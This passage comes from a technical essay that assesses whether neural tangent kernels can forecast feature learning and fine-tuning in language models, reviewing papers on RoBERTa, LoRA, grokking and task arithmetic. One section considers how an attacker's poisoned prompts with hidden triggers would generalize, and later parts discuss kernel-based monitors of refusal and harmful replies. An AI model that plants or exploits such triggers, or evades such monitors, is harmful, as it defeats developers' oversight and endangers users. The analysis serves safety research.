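| Fixed, rotationally invariant kernel | d³ | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Network that learns features | d²r + d·r³ | 1 million | 11 million |
| The same network on a new task, after pretraining | r³ | a handful | 1,000 |

The last row quantifies the transfer argument. The new task can be any cubic function of the same r directions as the old one, and only the output weights need retraining. Damian and colleagues confirmed this experimentally with a cubic target. A network pretrained on d² or more examples made progress with only a handful of examples of the new task, while one pretrained on d or fewer needed about d³.

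The guarantee requires H to have rank r, so the target must curve, on average, along every relevant direction. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ doesn't meet this requirement, because its second derivative, 6x₁, averages to zero. Adding a quadratic term makes the average nonzero. If the quadratic and cubic parts each make up half of the target's squared size, a network can learn the whole target from roughly a million examples. A kernel with between a million and a billion examples learns only the quadratic half. Damian and colleagues tested a version with d = 10 and a degree-4 term, and the NTK model learned only the quadratic part.

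Without the rank condition, feature learning can also need many examples. For some targets of degree p that depend on one direction in a d-dimensional input, Damian and colleagues give a heuristic lower bound of d^(p/2) examples for gradient-based learners. When d is 1,000, that is about 32,000 examples at degree 3 and a trillion at degree 8.

Real text has more structure than uniformly random inputs, which can help a kernel. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) replaces d with an effective dimension, which is smaller when the inputs vary mostly along a few directions and the target depends on those directions. If 1,000-dimensional inputs had an effective dimension of 50, a cubic target would need about 125,000 examples instead of a billion. However, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*,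 prove that the preference for low-degree polynomials holds for a wide range of input distributions, not just on the sphere.

These theorems also do not cover transformers, whose initial kernels can change under rotations that mix different token positions. They count only against the lazy infinite-width limit, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that other infinite-width limits can outperform it.

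### Same-or-different judgements

Sameness is a simple example of an abstract concept. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) trains networks to judge whether two symbols are the same, where each symbol is a random vector of d numbers. The network receives the two symbols side by side. The training pairs come from a fixed set of L symbols, and half of the pairs match. Every test pair uses new symbols, so memorizing the training symbols does not help.

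The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 to 4,096 units. Tong and Pehlevan divided the output by a constant γ and multiplied the learning rate by γ², so 1/γ acts as the output scale α from the previous section. Setting γ to 1 gives muP, and setting it to 0.00001 makes training almost completely lazy.

The rich networks were more than 90% accurate on new symbols after training on only three, while the lazy ones often needed hundreds or thousands. A hidden unit that subtracts one symbol from the other gives zero whenever the two match, whatever they are. During rich training, some units came close to subtracting the symbols and others came to add them, and the two kinds of unit together are enough to solve the task. In the lazy networks, the weights stayed near their random values, so the output had to rely on indirect statistical cues, such as the sum of all the input numbers varying more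 when the two symbols are the same.

Tong and Pehlevan prove that the lazy network's error is at most of order exp(−L/d²), so a number of symbols proportional to d² is enough. This upper bound does not prove that so many are necessary, but the simulations roughly followed the same scaling. The rich networks' accuracy did not depend on d. Slow fitting was part of the problem in Chizat and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, but it is a less likely explanation here because every network kept training well after its training accuracy converged.

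Rich networks also needed fewer training patterns when the inputs were images of bit patterns or of shapes made from five squares. On photographs from CIFAR-100, richer networks again tended to do better, but the richest did worst, and Tong and Pehlevan suspect overfitting. The inputs in that test were features from an already trained image network, so the test is closer to fine-tuning than to learning from random weights.

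### Delayed generalization

Grokking looks like a case where a fixed kernel describes only part of what a network learns. On the lazy-to-rich account from the previous section, the network first fits its training examples by effectively doing regression with its initial kernel, and this solution does not generalize. Accuracy on unseen problems rises only after the features change.

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) examines whether the test behind this account works for transformers. The test varies the output scale α and divides the learning rate by α². The researchers trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

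Dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the steps comparable for the squared loss and plain gradient descent. But AdamW already divides each gradient by its own recent size, which largely cancels α, so dividing the rate by α² as well makes the steps much smaller. It also weakens the weight decay, which common software multiplies by the learning rate. At α = 10, both the steps and the weight decay shrink a hundredfold.

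With the division, a larger α delayed generalization, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts, but it made generalization happen earlier when the learning rate was the same for every α. The apparent effect of laziness in this setting therefore came from the step size and weight decay.

Singh and colleagues also tracked the features of the training examples just before the output layer. The effective rank of these features, roughly the number of independent directions they fill, changed continuously throughout training, including while the model was still memorizing. The delay before the model generalized depended strongly on its architecture. The model generalized fastest when they normalized the inputs to the MLP, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. When they normalized only the inputs that determine attention scores, the model failed to generalize within 10,000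 passes through the data.

For these transformers, the initial kernel probably does not accurately describe even the memorizing phase, which strengthens the case against fixed kernels. However, the evidence comes only from small transformers on a single arithmetic task, and effective rank does not directly measure the NTK. The lazy-to-rich account may still be right for the squared loss and plain gradient descent.

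### Concepts and triggers that form during training

A kernel fixed before training can fit examples of a concept or trigger whose features form during training, so the safety inference that it cannot represent them is false if taken literally. St-Arnaud and colleagues explain that the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected ReLU network with at least two layers is invertible on any set of inputs if no two inputs point in the same direction. Kernel regression then reproduces any training labels exactly. If an attacker added prompts with a hidden trigger and harmful answers to the training data, a fixed kernel could fit all of them.

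The main limit of a fixed kernel is how well it generalizes to new prompts. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that kernel regression can fit its training data almost perfectly while predicting only the low-degree part of the target on new inputs. In the forum discussion, the post's author drew a similar distinction, agreeing that the NTK can approximate any function of a fixed number of inputs but arguing that what matters is how many examples this takes.

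How much this matters depends on the trigger. As a rough model, suppose 1,000 random numbers describe a prompt. If the trigger depends linearly on one of them, it is a degree-1 target, and a suitable fixed kernel can generalize from several thousand examples. If it depends on the product of three of them, it is a degree-3 target, and the kernel needs on the order of a billion examples. With 10,000 examples of the degree-3 trigger, the kernel would fit all the poisoned prompts but predict almost nothing about the trigger's effect on new ones. A network that had learned the product as a feature would respond to the trigger in new prompts too.

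A forecast from the fixed kernel would then underestimate the danger, because it would imply that the model had only memorized the trigger when it had generalized it. For the same reason, the forecast could underestimate how well refusal training carries over to new requests.

This criticism does not apply to a kernel computed after pretraining, if the relevant features have formed by then. One commenter on the forum post asked whether fine-tuning could be modelled as movement in the tangent space around the pretrained network, and was told it could. None of the arguments above rules that out.

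### Better optimizers and redefined features

Two papers defend the fixed kernel more directly. Sernau (2024, *Infinite Width Models That Work*) argues that a lack of feature learning is not enough to explain why infinite-width kernels perform poorly. If the random features of an infinitely wide network cover every possible setting of the hidden weights, the network already contains every feature that training could produce. The output layer only has to give the useful features more weight and the rest less. Sernau proves that any change to the features is then equivalent to some change to the output weights.

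A commenter on the forum post raised a similar possibility, citing "lottery ticket" experiments in which researchers prune a large random network and find a small subnetwork that performs well. The post's author replied that pruning is a form of optimization, because the number of possible subnetworks grows exponentially with the number of units. A kernel has to use all the random features without selecting or changing them, and probably only a tiny fraction are useful.

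Sernau attributes at least part of the standard NTK's poor performance to the optimizer, since standard NTK formulas imitate plain gradient descent. In a six-layer transformer trained for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text, Sernau replaced the MLPs with versions whose first layer is frozen, with standard NTKs, or with NTKs that imitate a variant of Adam. The standard NTK did worse than the frozen MLP, which cannot learn features either, so a lack of feature learning cannot explain that gap. The Adam-style NTK closely matched the frozen MLP at every width tested.

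That is good evidence that the optimizer matters. But an ordinary MLP learns features, and Sernau leaves to future work whether the Adam-style kernel comes to match one as width grows. The replacement also affected only the MLPs, so features could still form in the attention layers.

The sample-size theorem also applies with a better optimizer, because the output of Sernau's Adam-style kernel is still a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and Ghorbani and colleagues' bound holds for even the best possible coefficients in such a sum. An infinite network may contain every useful feature, but with a rotationally invariant kernel, identifying those features can still require an enormous number of examples.

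St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the lazy regime by redefining a feature as the state of a whole hidden layer instead of a single unit. They trained a ReLU network on text8, a standard text corpus, and measured how far its last hidden layer moved. The total movement was 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. The theory predicts that each unit moves less as width grows, but between these two widths the largest movement of any single unit rose from 0.10 to 0.14.

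They also prove that the inner product of two inputs' last-layer features changes during training, even at infinite width. This change is compatible with a fixed kernel because it shrinks to zero relative to the inner product as the network widens.

Yang and Hu tested whether the features that networks learned for individual words could solve word analogies, and the infinite-width NTK scored close to zero. St-Arnaud and colleagues' most useful criticism is that this network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so the features of different words had to be unrelated before training. With ReLU units and a second hidden layer, those features are correlated from the start.

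However, their own formula gives 1/π, or about 0.32, for this correlation between every pair of different words after one ReLU layer. Each word has its own input coordinate, so all pairs of words are equally far apart, and a rotationally invariant kernel preserves that. "Cat" is therefore as similar to "dog" as it is to "Tuesday" before training and, in the lazy limit, after training too.

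## The case that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model's kernel

A pretrained language model represents "cat" as more similar to "dog" than to "Tuesday", and a kernel computed from its weights can reflect that. Defenders of the kernel view of fine-tuning accept that pretraining builds features, but argue that fine-tuning mostly changes how much the model relies on each one. For example, a model that can already distinguish praise from complaint only has to learn to use that distinction when classifying film reviews.

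Malladi and colleagues wondered why a model with more than 100 million weights can be fine-tuned on a couple of dozen examples and still do well on new ones. If fine-tuning amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, that would explain it, because the number of weights would matter much less than how well the kernel's similarities suit the task.

### When there is little left to learn

Malladi and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that was pretrained to fill in missing words. To classify a review, they added "It was ___." to the end and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". This prompt turns classification into a fill-in-the-blank task like the one used in pretraining.

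Their theorem assumes that, before any fine-tuning, wider models fill these blanks better and an infinitely wide model fills them perfectly. More precisely, it assumes that g, the slope of the loss with respect to the output, tends to zero on every example of the task as the width grows. In the limit, fine-tuning for a fixed number of steps then meets both of their conditions for kernel behaviour: each update's effect on the output is linear, and the gradients keep their pretrained values. The theorem covers transformers, and it still holds if the model learned features during pretraining.

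The two-weight network shows why a small g has this effect. In one gradient step, the kernel predicts a change proportional to g, while the correction for both weights moving at once is proportional to g². If g is ten times smaller, the correction is ten times smaller relative to the kernel's prediction. Malladi and colleagues do a similar calculation for a three-layer linear network under muP. In pretraining, g is of order 1 and the correction is as large as the kernel's term, so features change. Only the kernel's term matters in fine-tuning, because g tends to zero.

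The theorem therefore describes a model that has almost nothing left to learn. This reasonably describes sentiment classification with a good prompt, but not fine-tuning meant to change a model's behaviour. If a model complies with harmful requests and the training data contain refusals, g starts large and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also excludes the common practice of attaching a new, randomly initialized output layer for each task, because a random layer gives wrong answers at any width.

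Malladi and colleagues made a rough check of the premise by comparing the average size of g in two versions of RoBERTa, 768 and 1,024 units wide. It was smaller in the wider model on four of nine tasks, the same on two and larger on three. This gives the premise little support, though the wider model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width, and they call it preliminary. They also found kernel behaviour on one of the tasks where g was larger, telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

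### A kernel for early Adam training

Early in Adam training with a small learning rate, the gradients have hardly changed, so dividing them by their recent size leaves little except their signs. Every weight then moves by about η, either up or down. For a training example u, the movement is −η · sign(g) · sign(∇f(u; w)), and the output on another input x changes by

change in f(x) ≈ −η · sign(g) · [∇f(x; w) · sign(∇f(u; w))]

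The bracket is the sign-based kernel. Suppose the gradient is (10, 0.1) for u and (0, 1) for x. The ordinary kernel between them is 0.1, but the sign-based kernel is 1, because Adam moves the second weight as far as the first.

Swapping x and u changes the sign-based kernel from 1 to 0.1, but ordinary kernel regression requires a symmetric kernel, whose value doesn't change when its inputs are swapped. Malladi and colleagues therefore used a special solver for the asymmetric kernel, and also tried a symmetric version with signs on both sides. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, the asymmetric version, which their theory supports, scored 22.7% with 16 examples per class. The symmetric version scored 58.1%, and actual fine-tuning with Adam scored 79.6%. They suspect that the solver caused the asymmetric version's low score. The two versions gave similar results on most other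 tasks.

Taking signs also discards the size of the error. Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as g shrinks, but the sign-based rule does so only if the developer lowers the learning rate. The theorem therefore assumes that the fine-tuning learning rate falls in proportion to g. Developers tend to use lower learning rates for fine-tuning than for pretraining, but they don't set them in proportion to g.

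### Fourteen classification tasks

In their main experiment, Malladi and colleagues used the smaller RoBERTa model, which has 125 million weights. They drew five random training sets for each of 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and fine-tuned the model on each set. They also computed the kernel at the pretrained weights, ran kernel regression on the same examples and, where it helped, added the result to the pretrained model's output.

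The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, where solving a task means reaching at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. On eight of those 12, including all four sentiment tasks, fine-tuning also passed the paper's tests for kernel behaviour. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five tasks with plain gradient descent, including a smaller set of runs with 512 examples per class.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, 16 | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuned, 512 | Kernel, 512 |
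|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 51.2 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 49.8 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| MNLI (the same, on more varied text) | 48.1 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 78.4 | 67.4 |
| TREC (question types) | 27.4 | 80.3 | 56.0 | 97.2 | 88.2 |

On SST-2, fine-tuning with 16 examples per class gained ten percentage points, and the kernel recovered 9.3 of them. On TREC, fine-tuning gained 53 points and the kernel recovered just over half. This fits the theory, since the pretrained model had far more to learn on TREC. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and Malladi and colleagues suggest that it did too little to indicate the task. They also attribute the other failures to awkward prompts. In SNLI and MNLI, for example, filling the blank with "Maybe" produces an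 ungrammatical sentence.

They offered these explanations after seeing the results, but a separate test supports them. When they reduced the SST-2 prompt to only a blank, fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, while the kernel fell from 88.3% to 78.3%. With no prompt and a new output layer, fine-tuning reached 79.7% and the kernel only 62.3%. Fine-tuning can apparently make up for a poor prompt by changing the model's features, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

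More data did not reliably close the gap. It widened on MNLI, from 6 points with 16 examples per class to 11 with 512, and also on QNLI and SNLI. On TREC it narrowed to 9 points. Fine-tuning for chat or safety often uses thousands of examples, so the close match on 16 film reviews of each kind may be a poor guide to it.

### What counted as kernel behaviour

The count of eight tasks depends on thresholds that Malladi and colleagues set by hand. They say they chose the thresholds for ease of presentation, and they urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

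Their test of linearization puts the weights that fine-tuning reached into the linearized model. A task passes if the linearized model achieves at least half of fine-tuning's improvement. To test for fixed features, they compute the kernel before and after fine-tuning and average the relative change of its entries. This average must be below 2. An entry that triples has changed by 2, so the whole kernel can almost triple and still count as fixed.

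Suppose the two-weight network starts at u = v = 1 and training raises its slope from 1 to 2.9. Its kernel nearly triples, from 2 to 5.8, which is a relative change of 1.9. The network still passes both tests, even with this much kernel change and with the linearized model missing about a quarter of the change in slope.

Many of the measured changes were well below the limit. On SST-2, the average relative change was 0.39 with 16 examples per class and 0.66 with 64. On TREC, it was 2.87 and 9.63, so TREC failed the test for fixed features. But under the symmetric sign-based kernel for Adam, TREC's changes were 1.33 and 1.38, so it passed, even though the kernel could not solve the task. The average change can also be small even when a few unusual inputs, such as prompts that contain a trigger, change a lot.

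Linearization could fail badly. On MNLI with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning with Adam raised the model's accuracy from 48.1% to 56.8%. The linearized model, given the same change in weights, scored 43.6%, below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

The threshold for solving a task is also lenient. If fine-tuning gets 93% of answers right, a kernel that gets 84% right passes even though it makes more than twice as many errors. A kernel can also solve a task that fine-tuning learns in another way. On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, the kernel came within about two points of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues think a very small learning rate would have been enough for this task, and that their search for the most accurate settings led to a larger one with more complex dynamics.

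### LoRA and the size of its matrices

LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. B has r columns and A has r rows, where the rank r is often 8. Training starts with A random and B zero, so the model initially computes the same function as the pretrained model.

For inputs x and x′, let h and h′ be the features that enter the layer. Let d and d′ be the gradients of the model's output with respect to the values that leave it. If fine-tuning trains W itself, the layer contributes

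(d · d′)(h · h′)

to the kernel. With LoRA, a small change in A has no effect at first because B is zero, so only B's gradient counts, and the contribution is

(d · d′)(Ah · Ah′)

Multiplying by A projects the features onto r random directions. With enough directions, this roughly preserves inner products, and therefore the kernel. Malladi and colleagues conclude that if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA does too, with nearly the same kernel.

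The theorem requires a far larger rank than developers use. If the features and gradients have length at most 1, keeping every kernel entry among N examples within ε of its original value requires a rank of about 20 · log(N)/ε². For 32 examples and an error of 0.1, that is about 6,900, or nine times the width of the RoBERTa model in the experiments. At rank 8, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure is above 1 for any allowed error, so it guarantees nothing. In the proof that LoRA inherits kernel behaviour, the rank also grows in proportion to the width.

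In practice rank 8 worked better than the theorem can explain. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, LoRA scored 89.1% against 89.0% for full fine-tuning, and their kernels scored 88.1% and 88.3%. The largest difference between the two kernels was about four points, on the entailment task RTE. But the theorem is conditional, so it doesn't show that training fewer weights keeps a model's features fixed, and it gives no reason to expect fixed features where full fine-tuning would have changed them.

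The linear approximation can be useful even if it does not hold for a whole training run. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, use it to choose the starting values of A and B so that LoRA's predictions end up as close as possible to those of full fine-tuning. They report that their method converges faster and performs better than other versions of LoRA. They also warn that in highly nonlinear models, even small changes in the weights can cause a large difference in loss between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

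### Holding the weights near their pretrained values

To keep fine-tuning close to the pretrained model, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add this penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²

Here ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance from the pretrained weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when pulling the weights back toward w₀ would not raise the training error.

They then bound how far the model moves and how much its outputs can differ from those of the linearized model. Let E be the size of the pretrained model's error on the training data. Let L limit how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and M how fast the gradients can. After training for a time t, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate,

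distance moved ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

gap in outputs ≤ 2L²E · (4ME/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The limit on the distance levels off at 2LE/λ, but the limit on the gap keeps growing, eventually in proportion to t. It grows because the proof compares the penalized network with a linearized model that has no penalty. The penalty restrains the network while the linearized model keeps fitting the data, so the two can diverge even if the network is perfectly linear. This mismatch produces the "+ 1" in the formula.

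It also means that a stronger penalty does not always tighten the bound. Early in training the bound is roughly L²E(4ME + λ)t², which rises with λ. It falls as λ rises only in longer runs. The bound keeps growing as training continues, and it carries no information once it passes 2E. Neither model's error on the training data rises above E, so their outputs on that data can never differ by more than 2E.

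The bound has other restrictions that matter for safety. It covers only the training examples, so it does not limit the gap on a new prompt. It also assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent with very small steps. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, though they suspect that fine-tuning often stays close to the pretrained weights without it.

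Their experiments do use cross-entropy and AdamW, with rank-8 LoRA on the smaller RoBERTa. The table shows selected results for SST-2 and for CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
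| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 narrowed the gap to the linearized model by about a fifth with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty of 50 narrowed it further but lowered accuracy by five points on CoLA and two on SST-2. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values does not guarantee a smaller gap. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.5 cut the distance the weights moved by almost three quarters, yet the gap grew from 2.79 to 3.33.

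Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the pretrained model's kernel to predict how well fine-tuning will go. They compute it on 32 examples and take its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest after adding a small constant to both. On Yelp reviews this took about four minutes, compared with almost 13 hours of fine-tuning. Tasks with lower condition numbers tended to reach higher accuracy, but tasks also differ in difficulty. When they varied which weights they trained on the Yelp reviews, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 while the accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

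### A proof that makes pretraining lazy too

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, drop the assumption that the pretrained model's error vanishes. For a transformer that predicts a number and has layers of width n, they prove that fine-tuning from pretrained weights changes the kernel by at most order 1/√n, and that the gap to the linearized model shrinks at about the same rate as n grows. The error from the changing kernel builds up during training, which they use to explain why a few passes through the data are usually enough.

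The proof relies on pretraining having been lazy as well. This limits the result's support for the kernel view, which would otherwise be much stronger because the result could cover fine-tuning that has a lot to change. The proof shows that pretraining leaves the weights within a distance of order 1/√n of their random starting point, in a region where the kernel hardly varies, and that fine-tuning stays in that region. The learning rate in the theorem is of order 1/n, the range in which standard scaling makes wide networks lazy.

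In such a model, the pretrained kernel is almost the same as the kernel at random initialization. Pretraining has not built the features that fine-tuning is supposed to reuse, and the objections to a kernel fixed before pretraining all apply. So the theorem is poor evidence about language models that did learn features during pretraining.

Sun and Raskutti also ran experiments on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights. They computed the pretrained kernel on 100 examples from each task and measured how quickly its eigenvalues decay. Their theory predicts that a task with faster decay needs fewer training examples. The ranking of three regression tasks and three classification tasks matched the prediction, although the top two regression tasks had decay rates of 0.60 and 0.58, with an uncertainty of up to 0.04. These results suggest that the pretrained kernel contains useful information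 about a task, but the experiments did not test whether the kernel stayed the same during fine-tuning.

### Adding and subtracting what models have learned

Task arithmetic is a way of editing models that works best when their outputs are linear in their weights. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. To combine two skills, a developer adds both task vectors to the pretrained weights, without further training.

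In the two-weight network with u = v = 2, suppose fine-tuning on one task adds 1 to u and fine-tuning on another adds 1 to v. Each update alone raises the slope from 4 to 6. The linearized model adds the two increases of 2 and predicts a slope of 8 when both updates are applied, but the true slope is 9. The extra 1 comes from the interaction between the updates. In a large model, such interactions could change behaviour that neither update changes alone.

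Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard proposed in 2023 to remove these interactions by training the linearized model itself, and found that this improved task arithmetic. The effects of task vectors then add up exactly. For the combined model to work, though, each vector must also leave the other task's outputs alone. In the linearized model, plain gradient descent produces a task vector that is a weighted sum of the gradients of its training examples. Its effect on a new input x is therefore

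c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_N K(x, x_N)

where x₁ to x_N are the task's training inputs and c₁ to c_N are numbers set by training. This is zero if x has no kernel similarity to any of them. Sun and Raskutti assume a condition of this kind and admit that it seems strong. On GPT-Neo, adding task vectors worked well when the vectors were nearly orthogonal, but also when they were not, so successful addition does not show that the condition holds.

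Sun and Raskutti also prove that subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at the task. But they define this as subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned weights, which restores the pretrained model. Their proof therefore shows only that fine-tuning had improved the model at the task, not that a developer could remove a harmful skill the model learned in pretraining.

A model that is linear by construction would also suit these safety tools, because its kernel could not change during fine-tuning, but it would be less accurate than a model fine-tuned in the usual way. Kernel regression at the pretrained weights amounts to training the linearized model, so the results of Malladi and colleagues give an idea of the loss. With 512 examples per class, kernel regression was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on SST-2, 9 on TREC and 11 on MNLI. Developers may accept the loss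 on tasks the model already nearly solves, but it would be hard to justify on tasks where the model has more to learn from fine-tuning.

### Longer answers and safety behaviour

In all of these experiments, the model outputs only a label or a number. A chat model generates hundreds of tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next. If an approximation wrongly predicts whether a reply begins with "Sure" or "Sorry", its later predictions are based on a different text from the one the model produces. Malladi and colleagues say their theory also covers models that generate text token by token, but they tested only fill-in-the-blank classification on a single model.

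Two models can also have similar accuracies but give different answers. On SST-2, the fine-tuned model misclassified 11.0% of reviews and the kernel misclassified 11.7%. If they never made mistakes on the same review, they would disagree on almost 23% of reviews. The actual rate is probably much lower, but a monitor has to be right about particular requests, so agreement on individual answers matters more than similar average accuracy.

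None of these experiments measured refusals, hidden triggers or emergent misalignment, and safety fine-tuning may well differ from them in the size of the starting error, which matters most to the theory. Fine-tuning a model on a few dozen harmful answers takes about as little data as Malladi and colleagues used. But a model that has learned to refuse gives those answers a very low probability, so its error starts out large, and their theorem assumes a small starting error.

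## The case for recomputing the kernel as the model changes

Unlike Malladi and colleagues' theorem, the one-step formula works even when the starting error is large. The case for recomputing the kernel is that the kernel is sound, and errors come from continuing to use one computed at old weights. A developer who recomputes it gets similarities that reflect whatever features the model has learned by then.

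### What recomputing gains and gives up

Suppose the two-weight network starts at u = v = 1 and trains on the input x = 1, whose correct answer is 4. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.001, its slope reaches 3.79 after 500 steps. A forecast made at the start, with the kernel fixed at 2, predicts 2.90. If the developer instead pauses after 250 steps, recomputes the kernel (now 5.7) and forecasts the remaining steps, the prediction is 3.72.

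The better forecast uses the weights at step 250, so it can't be made until the model has trained for 250 steps. Recomputing the kernel therefore loses the closed-form forecast that a fixed kernel allows.

A recomputed kernel still describes the effect of the next training step, the current similarities between examples, and the kernel's current eigenvectors. A developer could use these to find the examples in the next batch that would most raise the probability of a harmful reply, but not to predict whether the model will still refuse after another thousand steps.

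### How learned features enter the kernel

Kernel-target alignment measures how well a kernel's similarities match the correct answers. For a list of answers y, it is

(y · Ky) / (‖y‖² · ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Take one request that a model should answer (+1) and one that it should refuse (−1). If each has similarity 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, the alignment is 0.32. If training changes the similarity between them to −0.5, the alignment rises to 0.95.

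Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show where this growth comes from in a linear network with two layers and one output. When training starts from small weights, the hidden layer soon computes what is essentially a single feature. If v lists that feature's value on each training input and c is the weight that turns it into the output, the output is cv and the kernel is

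K = c² · XᵀX + v · vᵀ

The table XᵀX contains the inner products of the raw inputs, so it never changes. Once the network fits the answers y, v equals y/c, and the last term becomes a table of the products of the answers, divided by c². If the answers are +1 and −1, this term makes examples with the same answer more similar and examples with different answers less similar.

Large learning rates strengthen this effect. If the loss has curvature s along some direction, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs, so training becomes unstable when s exceeds 2/η. The largest curvature, called sharpness, tends to rise to about 2/η and then fluctuate around it, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Under squared loss, sharpness is roughly proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

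Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They started every run from the same weights, varied the learning rate, and stopped each run at roughly the same loss. The final kernel had higher alignment in runs with larger learning rates. In a run at the edge of stability, the alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while sharpness was falling. While sharpness was rising, the alignment hardly grew in one period and fell in another. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern, and their analysis of a linear network indicates that falling sharpness helps cause the growth in alignment.

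High alignment with one set of answers isn't always good for a monitor. In the extreme case where K is the table of products of answers, the kernel can't distinguish two requests with the same answer. If training teaches a model to answer both a harmless request and a subtly harmful one, a well-aligned kernel could make the two look more alike.

The kernel can also keep changing after its fastest movement ends. Fort and colleagues proposed in 2020 that networks learn features early in training and then become lazy. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested this on standard image networks. They measured the distance between two kernels as one minus their cosine similarity, which ignores changes in overall scale. The kernel moved quickly for about 2,000 steps, then more slowly within a narrow region they call a cone. The distance from a kernel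 saved at step 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 grew at first and then levelled off. In the later phase, a kernel saved somewhat earlier may therefore be about as inaccurate as one saved much earlier.

Freezing the kernel in the later phase still generally reduced test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a network normally up to some step, then trained its linearized version up to step 10,000. Test accuracy generally improved the later they switched, including for switches well after step 2,000. However, they report a setting in which the kernel never settled into a cone, and say that neither the cone nor the two phases are universal.

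### Finding features in the eigenvectors

If training puts learned features into the kernel, it may be possible to read them back out. An eigenvector of a kernel on N inputs assigns one number to each input. If the numbers are high for passages about to continue with a verb and low for the rest, the eigenvector works as a verb detector. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, looks for such detectors in trained networks as follows:

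1. Compute the gradient of every output on every input in a test set.
2. Take inner products of these gradients, which gives an N × N table for each pair of outputs.
3. Keep the table for one output, or stack the tables for all of them into one large matrix.
4. Find the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and compare them with features chosen independently.

In modular addition, the features are known. A small network trained to add a and b modulo 29 represents each number with sine and cosine waves at 14 frequencies, then forms waves in a + b and a − b, giving 28 waves for each of the four quantities. The trained network's kernel had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues. One block matched the waves in a and b, with an overlap of 27.5 out of 28 for a. The other matched the sum and difference waves, with an overlap of 26.5 out of 28 for the sum. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8.

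The block for a and b was already present before training. Each number has its own input coordinate, so the inner product of two pairs of numbers is zero unless they share a number in the same position. This is enough to produce waves as eigenvectors. Only the block for sums and differences, which emerged around the time of grokking, is evidence of learning.

A one-layer transformer provides stronger evidence because it solves the task with only a few frequencies, which depend on the random starting weights. It used two in the run that Lin analyses, and the leading eigenvectors of the kernels for individual layers matched waves at those frequencies, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4. An infinite-width kernel could not have identified these frequencies because it is the same for every random start.

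Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a Google language model with 270 million weights and 18 layers. Lin tested it on 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with grammatical labels for the word the model predicted next. For each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for the MLP's output matrix alone. The baseline was the top 25 principal components of the layer's activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. For each grammatical feature, Lin chose the best direction on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

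| Feature of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
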